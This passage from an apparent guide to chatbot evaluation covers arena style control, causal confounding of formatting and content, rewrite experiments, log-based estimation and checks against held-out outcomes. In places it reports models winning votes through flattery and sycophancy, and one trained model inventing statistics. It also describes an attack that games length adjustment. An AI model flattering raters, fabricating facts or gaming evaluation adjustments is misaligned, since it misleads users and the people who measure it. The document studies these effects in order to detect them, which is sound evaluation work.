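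P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s − g × d)).

The coefficient g is how much one standard deviation of extra bold text shifts the logarithm of A's odds. Software estimates g and every model's score together by finding the values that make the actual votes most probable. With several features, the formula has one such term for each.

The software can separate g from the scores because a model's formatting varies from answer to answer. If A beats B more often when A's lead in bold text is larger than usual, g is positive. The analyst then sets d to zero and uses the scores to estimate how the models would compare if their answers had equal amounts of bold text.

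Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that A's answers always have one standard deviation more bold text than B's, and that across the whole arena, this much extra bold text multiplies the odds of winning by 1.19. Dividing 1.5 by 1.19 gives odds of 1.26 to 1, so A's adjusted win rate is 55.8%. On the arena scale, its lead shrinks from 70 points to 40.

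### From length control to sentiment control

Researchers first used this kind of adjustment on an AI judge. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction, and then set the length term to zero.

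One check of the result was to tell models to be either concise or detailed. The baseline model's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending only on this instruction, while the adjusted rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The adjusted ranking also correlated more closely with the arena's (0.98 instead of 0.94 across 38 models), although the gain was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The arena did not yet adjust its ratings for style, so this suggests GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than human voters did. It doesn't show that adjusting human votes makes them a better measure of correctness.

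In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the arena, applied the idea to human votes. *Does style matter?* describes a regression with four features: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

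Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, or 28% higher odds of winning per standard deviation. Each of the other three style features added only 2 or 3%. Once style was controlled for, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th.

In 2025, Arena also began controlling for the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which an AI model sorted into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. With this sentiment control applied, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

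Sometimes, though, tone is part of doing the task well. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena says this is likely because some users had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me".

Style control became the default view of the arena's main text leaderboard in May 2025. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, in August 2025 while the team studied style's different effects on answers based on web searches.

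### The choice of features

The adjusted ranking depends on which features the analyst controls for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena built into a chat application, with statistical controls for length, formatting and loading time. Scale AI calculated the ranking with each control alone and with all three together.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
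|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks 3rd or 10th depending on which style control is used. An analyst who chose the features after seeing these results could favour almost any model in the table.

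Even with the same features, the coefficients can vary between sets of votes. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained the same base model into a chatbot, and people compared the chatbots in two rounds of voting. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 in the first round to −0.01 in the second, while the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. Each round had only about a thousand usable votes and the intervals overlap, so some of the change may be due to chance. Still, a coefficient estimated in one arena or year may not suit another.

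### The Compar:IA study

Zilinskas and colleagues ran the most detailed test of style control on human votes. They started with 137,293 decisive French votes from Compar:IA and rated 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed the text on the screen when the person voted, so later turns could not affect the measurements. They then estimated how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each formatting feature changed the odds of winning, first alone, then controlling for the other features, and finally controlling for length and language as well.

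| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The formatting estimates mostly shrink as more features are added to the regression. Long answers also tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, so a feature measured on its own gets credit for everything that usually accompanies it. The estimates for bold text and varied vocabulary (few repeated words within each stretch of about 50) held up best. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements. The smaller sample doesn't explain the drop for bold text, because its formatting-only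 estimate on the same votes was 20.4%.

The effect of length depended on how long the answers already were. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This may partly explain why HUMAINE found that wordier models did slightly worse.

A single coefficient can also obscure differences between tasks. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning when users asked for code, but 6.1% lower odds when they asked for writing. The overall estimate was close to zero, so an adjustment based on it would remove too little from some contests and too much from others. These task figures are exploratory because simple keyword rules sorted the prompts by task.

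Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full regression, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one prompt and 3.1% when they voted after several. Voters may rely more on layout when they have little else to judge by. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may have different questions or habits.

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Style control changed the live leaderboard, which uses a different set of votes, even more. In July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

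Someone who expects GPT-5.3 to be among the best models will find the adjusted list more believable. To test whether that list is a better guide to capability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted | Change from adjusting for formatting (95% interval) |
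|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad capability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) |
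| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the estimated agreement with all seven benchmarks, but the interval for each change includes zero. The full adjustment lowered it for six. The benchmarks are not independent tests, because many of the same models appear on several of them and tend to do well or badly on all of them. Seven results in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem.

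The data therefore don't show that style control makes a ranking worse, but they make a large improvement unlikely for the models covered, because the interval for the broadest benchmark rules out a gain of more than about 0.05. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium moved furthest on the live leaderboard but were not matched to that benchmark, so their new positions remain untested.

Huang and colleagues found much the same with their ten chatbots. Progress on benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with the raw human ratings and 0.72 with the adjusted ones. Ten models are too few to detect a small difference, but adjustment brought no visible gain in this second arena either.

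### Why adjustment can remove real quality

If voters were simply biased towards tidy or long answers, removing that bias should bring the ratings closer to measured capability. A causal diagram shows why it may not. Each arrow means "influences":

- model → content → vote
- model → style → vote
- content → style

The first two lines are separate ways a model can win, and style control is meant to remove the second. The third line makes this difficult, because an answer's content partly determines its style. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

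LMSYS calls style features confounders, while Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the vote. "Mediator" is more accurate when the arena pairs models at random, because the length of an answer can't affect which model the voter was given. With random pairing, the raw rating is already a fair estimate of which model people choose. The adjusted rating estimates which model people would choose if the measured style features were equal. That estimate is right only if the regression includes everything that influences both style and votes, but it omits content, which influences both.

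Adjusting for style can erase a real lead, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters care only about correctness and ignore bold text. A careful answer beats a careless one 60% of the time, and careful answers always have one standard deviation more bold text. The regression contains no measure of care, so it attributes the effect of care to bold text and estimates that the extra bold text multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5. Suppose also that model C always answers carefully and model D never does. C wins 60% of their contests, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Style control divides those odds by 1.5 and rates the two models equal, although C's whole lead came from better answers.

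If care made no difference and raters simply liked bold text, the votes and formatting counts would be identical, and the tie would be correct. More votes wouldn't help distinguish the two cases, because they differ in something the regression leaves out.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that models that use more formatting tend to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that formatting wins votes or that stronger models organise their answers better. They conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed can separate these explanations.

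Adjusting for loading time can also remove votes that a model earned with better answers. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer slower answers, and suggests that they may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. But some models are slow because they reason before answering, and Scale AI also found that this reasoning helped Claude models on difficult prompts.

*RSI Arena* provides another example. After the first round, each agent received the votes on the chatbot it had trained, then trained it again. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had often given very short answers, with 21% under 150 characters. In the second round, its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below.

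A rating adjusted for length can still be closely related to length. Huang and colleagues had adjusted for it, but in the first round a chatbot's typical answer length still had a correlation of 0.72 with its adjusted rating, compared with 0.78 with its raw one. The longer answers may really have been more useful, in which case the adjustment also removed some quality. Or the adjustment may have captured only part of the voters' liking for length.

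In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines human preference with the correctness of the claims in a model's answers, because checking facts is slow and votes may not reflect accuracy. Unlike style control, this ranking adds information that the votes may lack. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* lists it among the corrections that readers have to switch on.

### What the adjustment leaves in

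Style control can also remove too little. A model that subtly flatters its users has another route to winning:

- model → flattery → vote

If the regression has no term for flattery, votes won by flattery still count toward the model's rating. Flattery that raises the odds of winning by 20% adds about 32 points. Adjusting for other features can increase the distortion. For example, if the flattering model writes shorter answers than its rivals, a control for length will raise its rating further.

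Sentiment control catches only some sycophancy. A cheerful answer full of praise would probably count as positive or very positive. But a model that calmly agrees with a user's mistaken belief may count as neutral, because the classifier measures only tone, not whether the agreement is deserved. Analysts can have an AI judge score sycophancy directly, as Prolific did, but any sycophancy the judge misses still affects the rating.

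Developers can also exploit the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack in which they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Without adjustment, the resulting set had a win rate of 3.7%. A simple version of the adjustment attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length effects reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

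Adjusting votes for length may not fully remove its effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one small model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% when the researchers changed only the answer length they requested. Once developers know which features an arena measures, they also have an incentive to look for other features that appeal to voters.

### Publishing both ratings

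Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment removes. Comparing the two rankings is a sensitivity check. If a model stays in the same place, its rank doesn't depend much on the measured features, though it may still depend on flattery or something else nobody measured. If it moves 40 places, which rank is right depends on whether its formatting and length make its answers better, and the votes alone aren't enough to determine that.

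The raw and adjusted ratings are also more informative together than either is alone. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra had about the same adjusted rating as NVIDIA's own version of the model (1,061 and 1,054), but their raw ratings were 1,041 and 1,134. In 65 additional contests between them, some with web search, people chose NVIDIA's version 39 times and the Astra-trained one 18 times. A reader with only the adjusted ratings would miss this clear preference, and a reader with only the raw ratings would not know that length and formatting could account for the difference.

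The check is most convincing if the analyst chooses which features to control for before seeing the results, because Gemini 2.5 Flash moved so far under different controls. It also takes little work, since Arena released its ranking software, Arena-Rank, as an open-source package in December 2025. The package includes the style-control method, so anyone with suitable voting data can calculate both ratings.

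A developer can run the same check on an A/B test of two variants. If B wins 60% of the votes before adjustment and 56% after, most of its lead doesn't depend on the measured features. If the adjusted figure is 50%, B's answers may only be better presented, or their content may be better too. The developer should then test the content separately before releasing or rejecting B.

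## Which experiments show what caused a win?

Style control works on votes that people have already cast, and those votes may lack the comparison a developer needs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that nobody can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. If a new variant's better-reasoned answers always have headings, the developer has to create some answers with the better reasoning but no headings, and others with headings but without the better reasoning.

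### Crossing content with style

The developer first collects answers from the old and new variants to the same prompts. A language model then rewrites each answer in the other variant's style, so that every prompt has four versions. Software picks one of the four at random and shows it to a rater beside an answer from a baseline model, which stays the same throughout. In an invented example, the four versions have these win rates against the baseline:

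| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old content | 50% | 56% |
| New content | 51% | 57% |

An ordinary A/B test compares only the two original variants, at 50% and 57%. Testing the other two versions as well shows that the new style adds six points to either content and the new content adds one point in either style, so six of the seven points come from style.

With 10,000 votes for each version, the standard error of each effect is about half a point, so the style effect is twelve standard errors from zero and the content effect is two. Even with 40,000 votes in all, the developer could be nearly certain that the style wins votes but only fairly confident that the content does.

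The effects of content and style may not simply add. If new content in the new style won 60% of comparisons, the style would add six points to the old content but nine to the new, perhaps because headings help more when the argument has clear steps. Style's share of the gain would then depend on the content it was tested with, so the developer should report all four numbers.

Rewriting both variants' answers in one common style takes less work, because it needs only two versions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used another model to rewrite answers this way for AI judges that favour their own answers. The judges' bias shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that content contributed to it. If one variant still leads after the rewrite, that is evidence of a difference in content, but this design can't measure how many votes the original style won.

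### When rewriting changes the content

These designs assume that the rewriter changes only the style. Language models often change more than that. When Cho and colleagues asked for one style, they found side effects on others. Changing "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain" makes a sentence more confident, but also strengthens its claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) asked 129 people to compare human-written scientific findings with a model's rewrites and judge which text was more confident. A developer can run the same check on its own rewrites. It can also rewrite answers to questions with known answers and count how many are still correct.

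A stricter method fixes the content in advance. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a model inserted two given answers into text in a chosen style and put tags around the core of each answer. The procedure then checked that the two texts were identical outside the tags and that this shared text didn't reveal the answer. The method works better for short factual answers than for long explanations, where the reasoning runs through the whole text.

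Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for some of the rewriter's errors by rewriting twice. They tested the idea on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

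The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new text so that it began with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had corrected spelling, so comparing them gave the correct effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

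The same correction works in the voting example. Suppose the rewriter tidies every answer it rewrites, which adds two points to the answer's win rate. The old answer wins 50% in its original form and 58% in the new style, so the new style seems to add eight points. If the developer has the rewriter turn the restyled answer back into the old style, it wins 52%, and comparing the two rewrites gives the true difference of six points. In the full crossed design, the developer would therefore show raters double rewrites in place of the two original versions.

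Rewriting twice removes a side effect only if it is the same in both directions. If the rewriter drops caveats when making an answer confident and adds them when making one tentative, the two texts will still differ in caveats. The method also assumes that a side effect changes the score by the same amount in either style. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites. They tested the method on reward models, not on people.

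In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the method to human raters. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and collected three human judgements per pair. They also scored the pairs with reward models and AI judges. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must usually have preferred the list too. This is more direct evidence than arena votes that lists win approval when the content stays nearly the same, though all the prompts were single-sentence questions.

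The result was different for sycophancy, where AI judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time but people preferred it only about half the time. This seems to contradict the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people rewarded agreement. A likely reason is that Bharadwaj and colleagues generated the opinions in the prompts, so the raters were reading flattery aimed at someone else. A developer who tests for sycophancy with hired raters and other people's prompts may therefore miss an exploit that works on users.

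### Using the answer nobody saw

Each extra feature doubles the number of versions, so testing every combination of five features takes 32. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, warn that such experiments need large samples and that some combinations of features make no sense. They propose using the variation that models already produce. To compare two models, software sends the user's prompt to both and shows the user only one of the answers, picked at random. The user rates it, and the developer records the features of both answers.

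The unshown answer can't affect the rating, but its features carry information about the prompt. In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether lists raise ratings on a ten-point scale, and 1,000 people take part:

| Which of the two answers has a list | Users | Average rating if shown a list | Average rating if shown no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 8.0 | – |
| Neither | 400 | – | 6.0 |
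| Only one | 200 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

A developer who ignored the unshown answers would compare the 500 people who saw a list with the 500 who didn't. Their ratings average 7.84 and 6.20, a gap of 1.64 points. Most of it has nothing to do with lists. Both models use lists for how-to questions, and people who ask such questions happen to be easier to please. In the last row, chance alone decided who saw the list, and the gap is only 0.2. The estimate is therefore

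effect = average rating when only the shown answer has a list − average rating when only the unshown answer has one.

Athey and colleagues prove that this difference is an average causal effect even if unrecorded user traits influence both the answers users get and the ratings they give. The developer has to drop the 800 cases where the two answers match, because they contain no contrast. Counting them as zeros would shrink the estimate from 0.2 to 0.04.

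The unshown answers can also be used to test ordinary analyses. Among people who saw an answer with a list, ratings averaged 8.0 if the unshown answer also had a list and 7.2 if it didn't. The unshown answer can't have caused this 0.8-point difference because nobody saw it, so a difference like this suggests that the prompts or the users differ between the two groups.

The proof requires a random choice with known probabilities. If the system favours certain answers, the developer must weight each rating by one divided by the probability of showing that kind of answer. If nobody recorded the probability, the developer can rerun the system on the same prompt until that kind of answer has appeared a set number of times. For example, if the developer stops at the fifth answer with a list, and it appears on the twentieth run, the estimated weight is 20/5, or 4. This estimate is right on average,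 provided the model, prompt and settings have not changed since the user's visit.

The 0.2 points still include the effects of whatever tends to come with a list, which may be extra length or better organisation. The developer can remove the effect of length by keeping only pairs that differ in lists but match in length, but no such pairs exist if the two features always change together. If the new variant always uses lists and the old one never does, the measured "effect of lists" is the effect of the whole variant. The developer can also have one variant answer each prompt twice and look for pairs where, by chance, only one answer has a list.

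This design could supply the missing evidence on unfounded confidence. Using questions with known answers, a developer could select pairs in which both answers are wrong but one is worded more confidently. If raters scored the more confident answers higher, that would mean confidence, or something that accompanies it, raises the ratings of wrong answers.

Athey and colleagues support the proposal only with proofs and a worked mathematical example, so we don't know how well it works with real chatbot users. It suits long answers, which people find hard to compare side by side, but ratings of single answers can miss real differences. In the embassy experiment by Derner and colleagues, for example, people did better with the friendly chatbot but did not rate it as significantly more helpful.

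### Adding logs and replays to a small experiment

Usage logs contain far more ratings than most experiments, but they mislead when users choose their own model. Suppose two models are equally good. Generous users approve of 80% of answers from either one, and strict users approve of 50%. If generous users make up 80% of model B's audience and 20% of model A's, the logs will show a 74% approval rate for B and 56% for A. If random assignment gave each model equal numbers of generous and strict users, both would score 65%.

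*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines such logs with replays and a small experiment that assigns models at random. In a replay, the developer reruns each model on stored prompts and records the answers without showing them to anyone.

The experiment provides a scoring rule, r(x, m), the average rating that users give to answer m on prompt x. The replays provide the answers that each model tends to give. The value of a model on a prompt is then

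value = the average of r(x, m) over the answers m that the model gives to x.

A model might answer a prompt step by step in 70% of replays and briefly in the other 30%. If step-by-step answers average a rating of 0.8 in the experiment and brief answers average 0.5, the model's expected rating on that prompt is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Its overall value is the average of these expected ratings across prompts.

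The theorem guarantees that, given unlimited data, the experiment and the replays together are enough to find these values. A valid comparison doesn't need the logs, and the guarantee holds even if they are as biased as in the example above. The logs only make the estimates more precise when the experiment is small.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The experiment must assign models at random, and its prompts must come from the same population that the developer cares about.
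- The replays must reproduce what the live model would have written, and the experiment must have included answers like those in the replays. It covers only models that took part in the experiment, so it can't evaluate a variant that no user has tried.
- The model may affect the rating only through its answer. This fails if users can see the model's name or if one model is slower.
- The user's hidden traits may not influence the answer except through the recorded prompt and context. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit the theorem to single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's reactions shape what the model writes next.

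They tested several ways of using the logs, with stored summaries of 48 news articles by 20 summarisation systems as test data. The table gives each method's regret, which is the average score lost by using the system it recommends for each article instead of the best one. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Logged ratings | Experimental ratings | Logs only | Experiment only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
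| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The logs helped when the experiment had 20 ratings, but with 200 it did slightly better without them. These differences are small, and some may be noise, since even the experiment-only method, which ignores the logs, had a regret of 0.0170 in one setting and 0.0140 in the other with 20 ratings. The test also involved no live users. An AI judge scored the summaries, and the researchers simulated both the logs and the experiment from those scores. They advise developers to confirm any decision with a live randomised test.

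The scoring rule is in effect a reward model trained on randomised data. Randomisation prevents users' choice of model from distorting the rule's predictions of what they will approve of, but the rule will still give flattery high scores if users reward it.

### Everyday safeguards

Simpler precautions rule out causes of a win that have nothing to do with the answers. If a chatbot has memory, the developer should assign each user, not each conversation, to one variant. Otherwise one variant can influence the other's results. Suppose variant A praises someone's business plan on Monday, and the memory feature stores a note that the plan is strong. On Tuesday the same person gets variant B, which reads the note and praises the plan more than it otherwise would. The test will then understate the difference between the variants.

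Assigning each user to one model leaves fewer independent observations. If each person has ten conversations and ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the result is 2.8 times (1 + 9 × 0.2) what it would be if the conversations were independent. A developer who analyzes the conversations as if they were independent will see many false wins.

Testing a variant against itself can catch such mistakes. The developer splits users into two groups, gives both the same model and runs the usual analysis. With a 5% threshold, about one such test in twenty should show a significant difference. If the analyst wrongly treated the ten conversations as independent, about 24% of the tests would show one. Singh and colleagues ran a public version of this test when they entered two identical models on the arena.

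In side-by-side comparisons, software should also randomise which answer appears first. If raters choose the left-hand answer 53% of the time when two answers are equally good, a variant always shown on the left gains three percentage points from its position alone. Random order cancels this advantage and lets the developer measure it. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which asked 100 students to compare AI answers with real posts from a question-and-answer site, randomised the order for each pair and did not tell raters which answer came from the AI.

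Hiding the source matters because people may favour whatever they believe is new. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) measured this by giving 48 people four pairs of products: mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic details, such as colour and font, and in their labels, one "old" and the other "new". The researchers balanced the order, position, cosmetic details and labels across participants.

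Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". The label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. People rated whichever chatbot version they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other, identical version. Performance changed less, though people made 9.7% fewer misses with the "new" mouse. People who were enthusiastic about technology also showed the bias in their judgements.

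A 77% preference among 48 people is almost four standard errors from an even split, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is the largest of several results, so it probably overstates the typical effect. It also comes from an explicit label, which arenas avoid by hiding model names. Users in a company's live test may still work out that they have a new model from an announcement or a change in how it responds.

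Speed needs similar treatment, because Chen and colleagues found that the same text won far fewer votes when it appeared all at once. Software can wait until both answers are ready and then reveal them at the same pace. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' preferences, instead analyses response time and style as possible confounders after voting. Equal timing is safer, because slower models may also reason more carefully, and a statistical adjustment can't easily separate the effect of speed from that of reasoning. If faster answers are part of the planned release, the developer can test each combination of speed and content, as with style.

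Some effects of novelty appear only over time. Ma and colleagues cite research on activity trackers, virtual reality and educational games in which use rose at first and then fell as the novelty wore off. To detect this, a developer can keep a small random share of users on the old variant as a control group for months after the launch. If the new variant leads by three points in the first week and by one point after three months, most of the early gain was temporary.

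The comparison should include everyone originally assigned to each group. If dissatisfied people leave one group and the developer counts only those who remain, that group will look happier than it was. Reading about the new model or using it elsewhere can also affect how people in the control group respond. As another check, the developer can compare existing customers with people who have just joined, because newcomers aren't used to the old version.

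### Why a content effect may not be an improvement

In the crossed example, splitting the win into one point from content and six from style doesn't show how much of it is real improvement. A variant may win votes in any style because its content agrees with users' false beliefs instead of correcting them, or because it invents statistics, as the trained model did in Wen and colleagues' reading task. A change in style can also be a real improvement, as with the numbered list that helps someone reset a router.

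Settling such cases requires a definition of quality, which no experiment can supply. That definition can even determine which statistical method works best. Jin and Syrgkanis also tested their methods on software patches, scoring each patch partly on whether it fixed the bug and partly on qualities such as its size and focus. Using the logs only to learn which features of a patch to examine worked best when the fix counted for little in the score, but methods that used the logged ratings directly did better when it counted for more. The developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give a working fix relative to tidiness before choosing how to analyse the data.

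## What else should improve if the gain is real?

Once developers have defined the target quality, they can look for an outcome that a good first impression can't produce. Suppose a new variant of a coding assistant wins more votes. If it writes better programs, more of them should pass tests that neither the model nor the raters have seen, but the pass rate should stay the same if it only explains its programs more appealingly.

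A held-out measure helps show whether a gain in rater preference is real. It should be kept out of training and selection, and it should also depend on something other than what people think of an answer when they read it, because flattery that won over one panel of raters will probably win over a new one.

The measure must also be sensitive enough to detect a real improvement. Developers can check this by scoring a model they know is worse, such as a much smaller one. If it scores as well as the current model, the measure would probably miss an improvement too.

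| Outcome | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with known solutions | Share of mathematics problems solved | The developer may have trained on similar problems |
| Task completion | Whether a user's router works after the chat | People may complete tasks that were not worth doing |
| Work kept or reverted later | Share of AI-written code still in use after a month | People keep errors that they haven't noticed |
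| Ratings after the consequences | Satisfaction with a purchase after using it | Some consequences never come to light |
| Effects on the user weeks later | Knowledge, health or relationships after a month | Many other influences add noise |

Outcomes lower in the table are usually closer to what matters to users, but they take longer to measure.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Experienced programmers can misjudge whether a tool helps them, even on their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They asked 16 programmers to list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They then randomly chose, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI.

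Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning also predicted a large saving.

The programmers recorded their own times in both conditions, so they probably misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. Someone who clicks thumbs-up because a chatbot "saved me hours" is making the same guess.

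The trial was small and used tools from early 2025. It also compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that people misjudge which of two models makes them faster.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now worked an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The new recruits worked an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. A test of two AI variants largely avoids this problem, because nobody has to give up AI.

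Even when people judge their speed accurately, the value of their work may not rise as much. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project had little need for one. All these estimates are self-reported. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two of the survey's measures of value. METR could see public results from two of those people and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

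Some objective measures are also easy to inflate. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can produce more lines of code by writing the same function at greater length, and more pull requests (proposed code changes) by splitting the work into smaller pieces. They avoided this by having programmers define each task before random assignment.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much the choice of outcome matters. It used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

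| Outcome | Level with AI tools (1 = without) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps also grew in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them yet. The data can't separate these explanations.

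Although releases rose only 30%, the rest of the code may still be useful. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code written and releases to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. If reviewers are the bottleneck, a better coding model might not increase releases at all. A developer comparing two models would learn more by checking whether reviewers accept each change and whether it is still in use a month later than by counting releases.

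Like METR's trials, this study mainly compares AI with no AI. It also compares generations of tools, which is closer to comparing variants, but the programmers chose which tools to adopt.

### Ratings given after the consequences

When people rate advice immediately, they have to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether waiting for the outcome removes this problem. In its main task, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products. The chatbot can see every feature, but the shopper has to ask about them.

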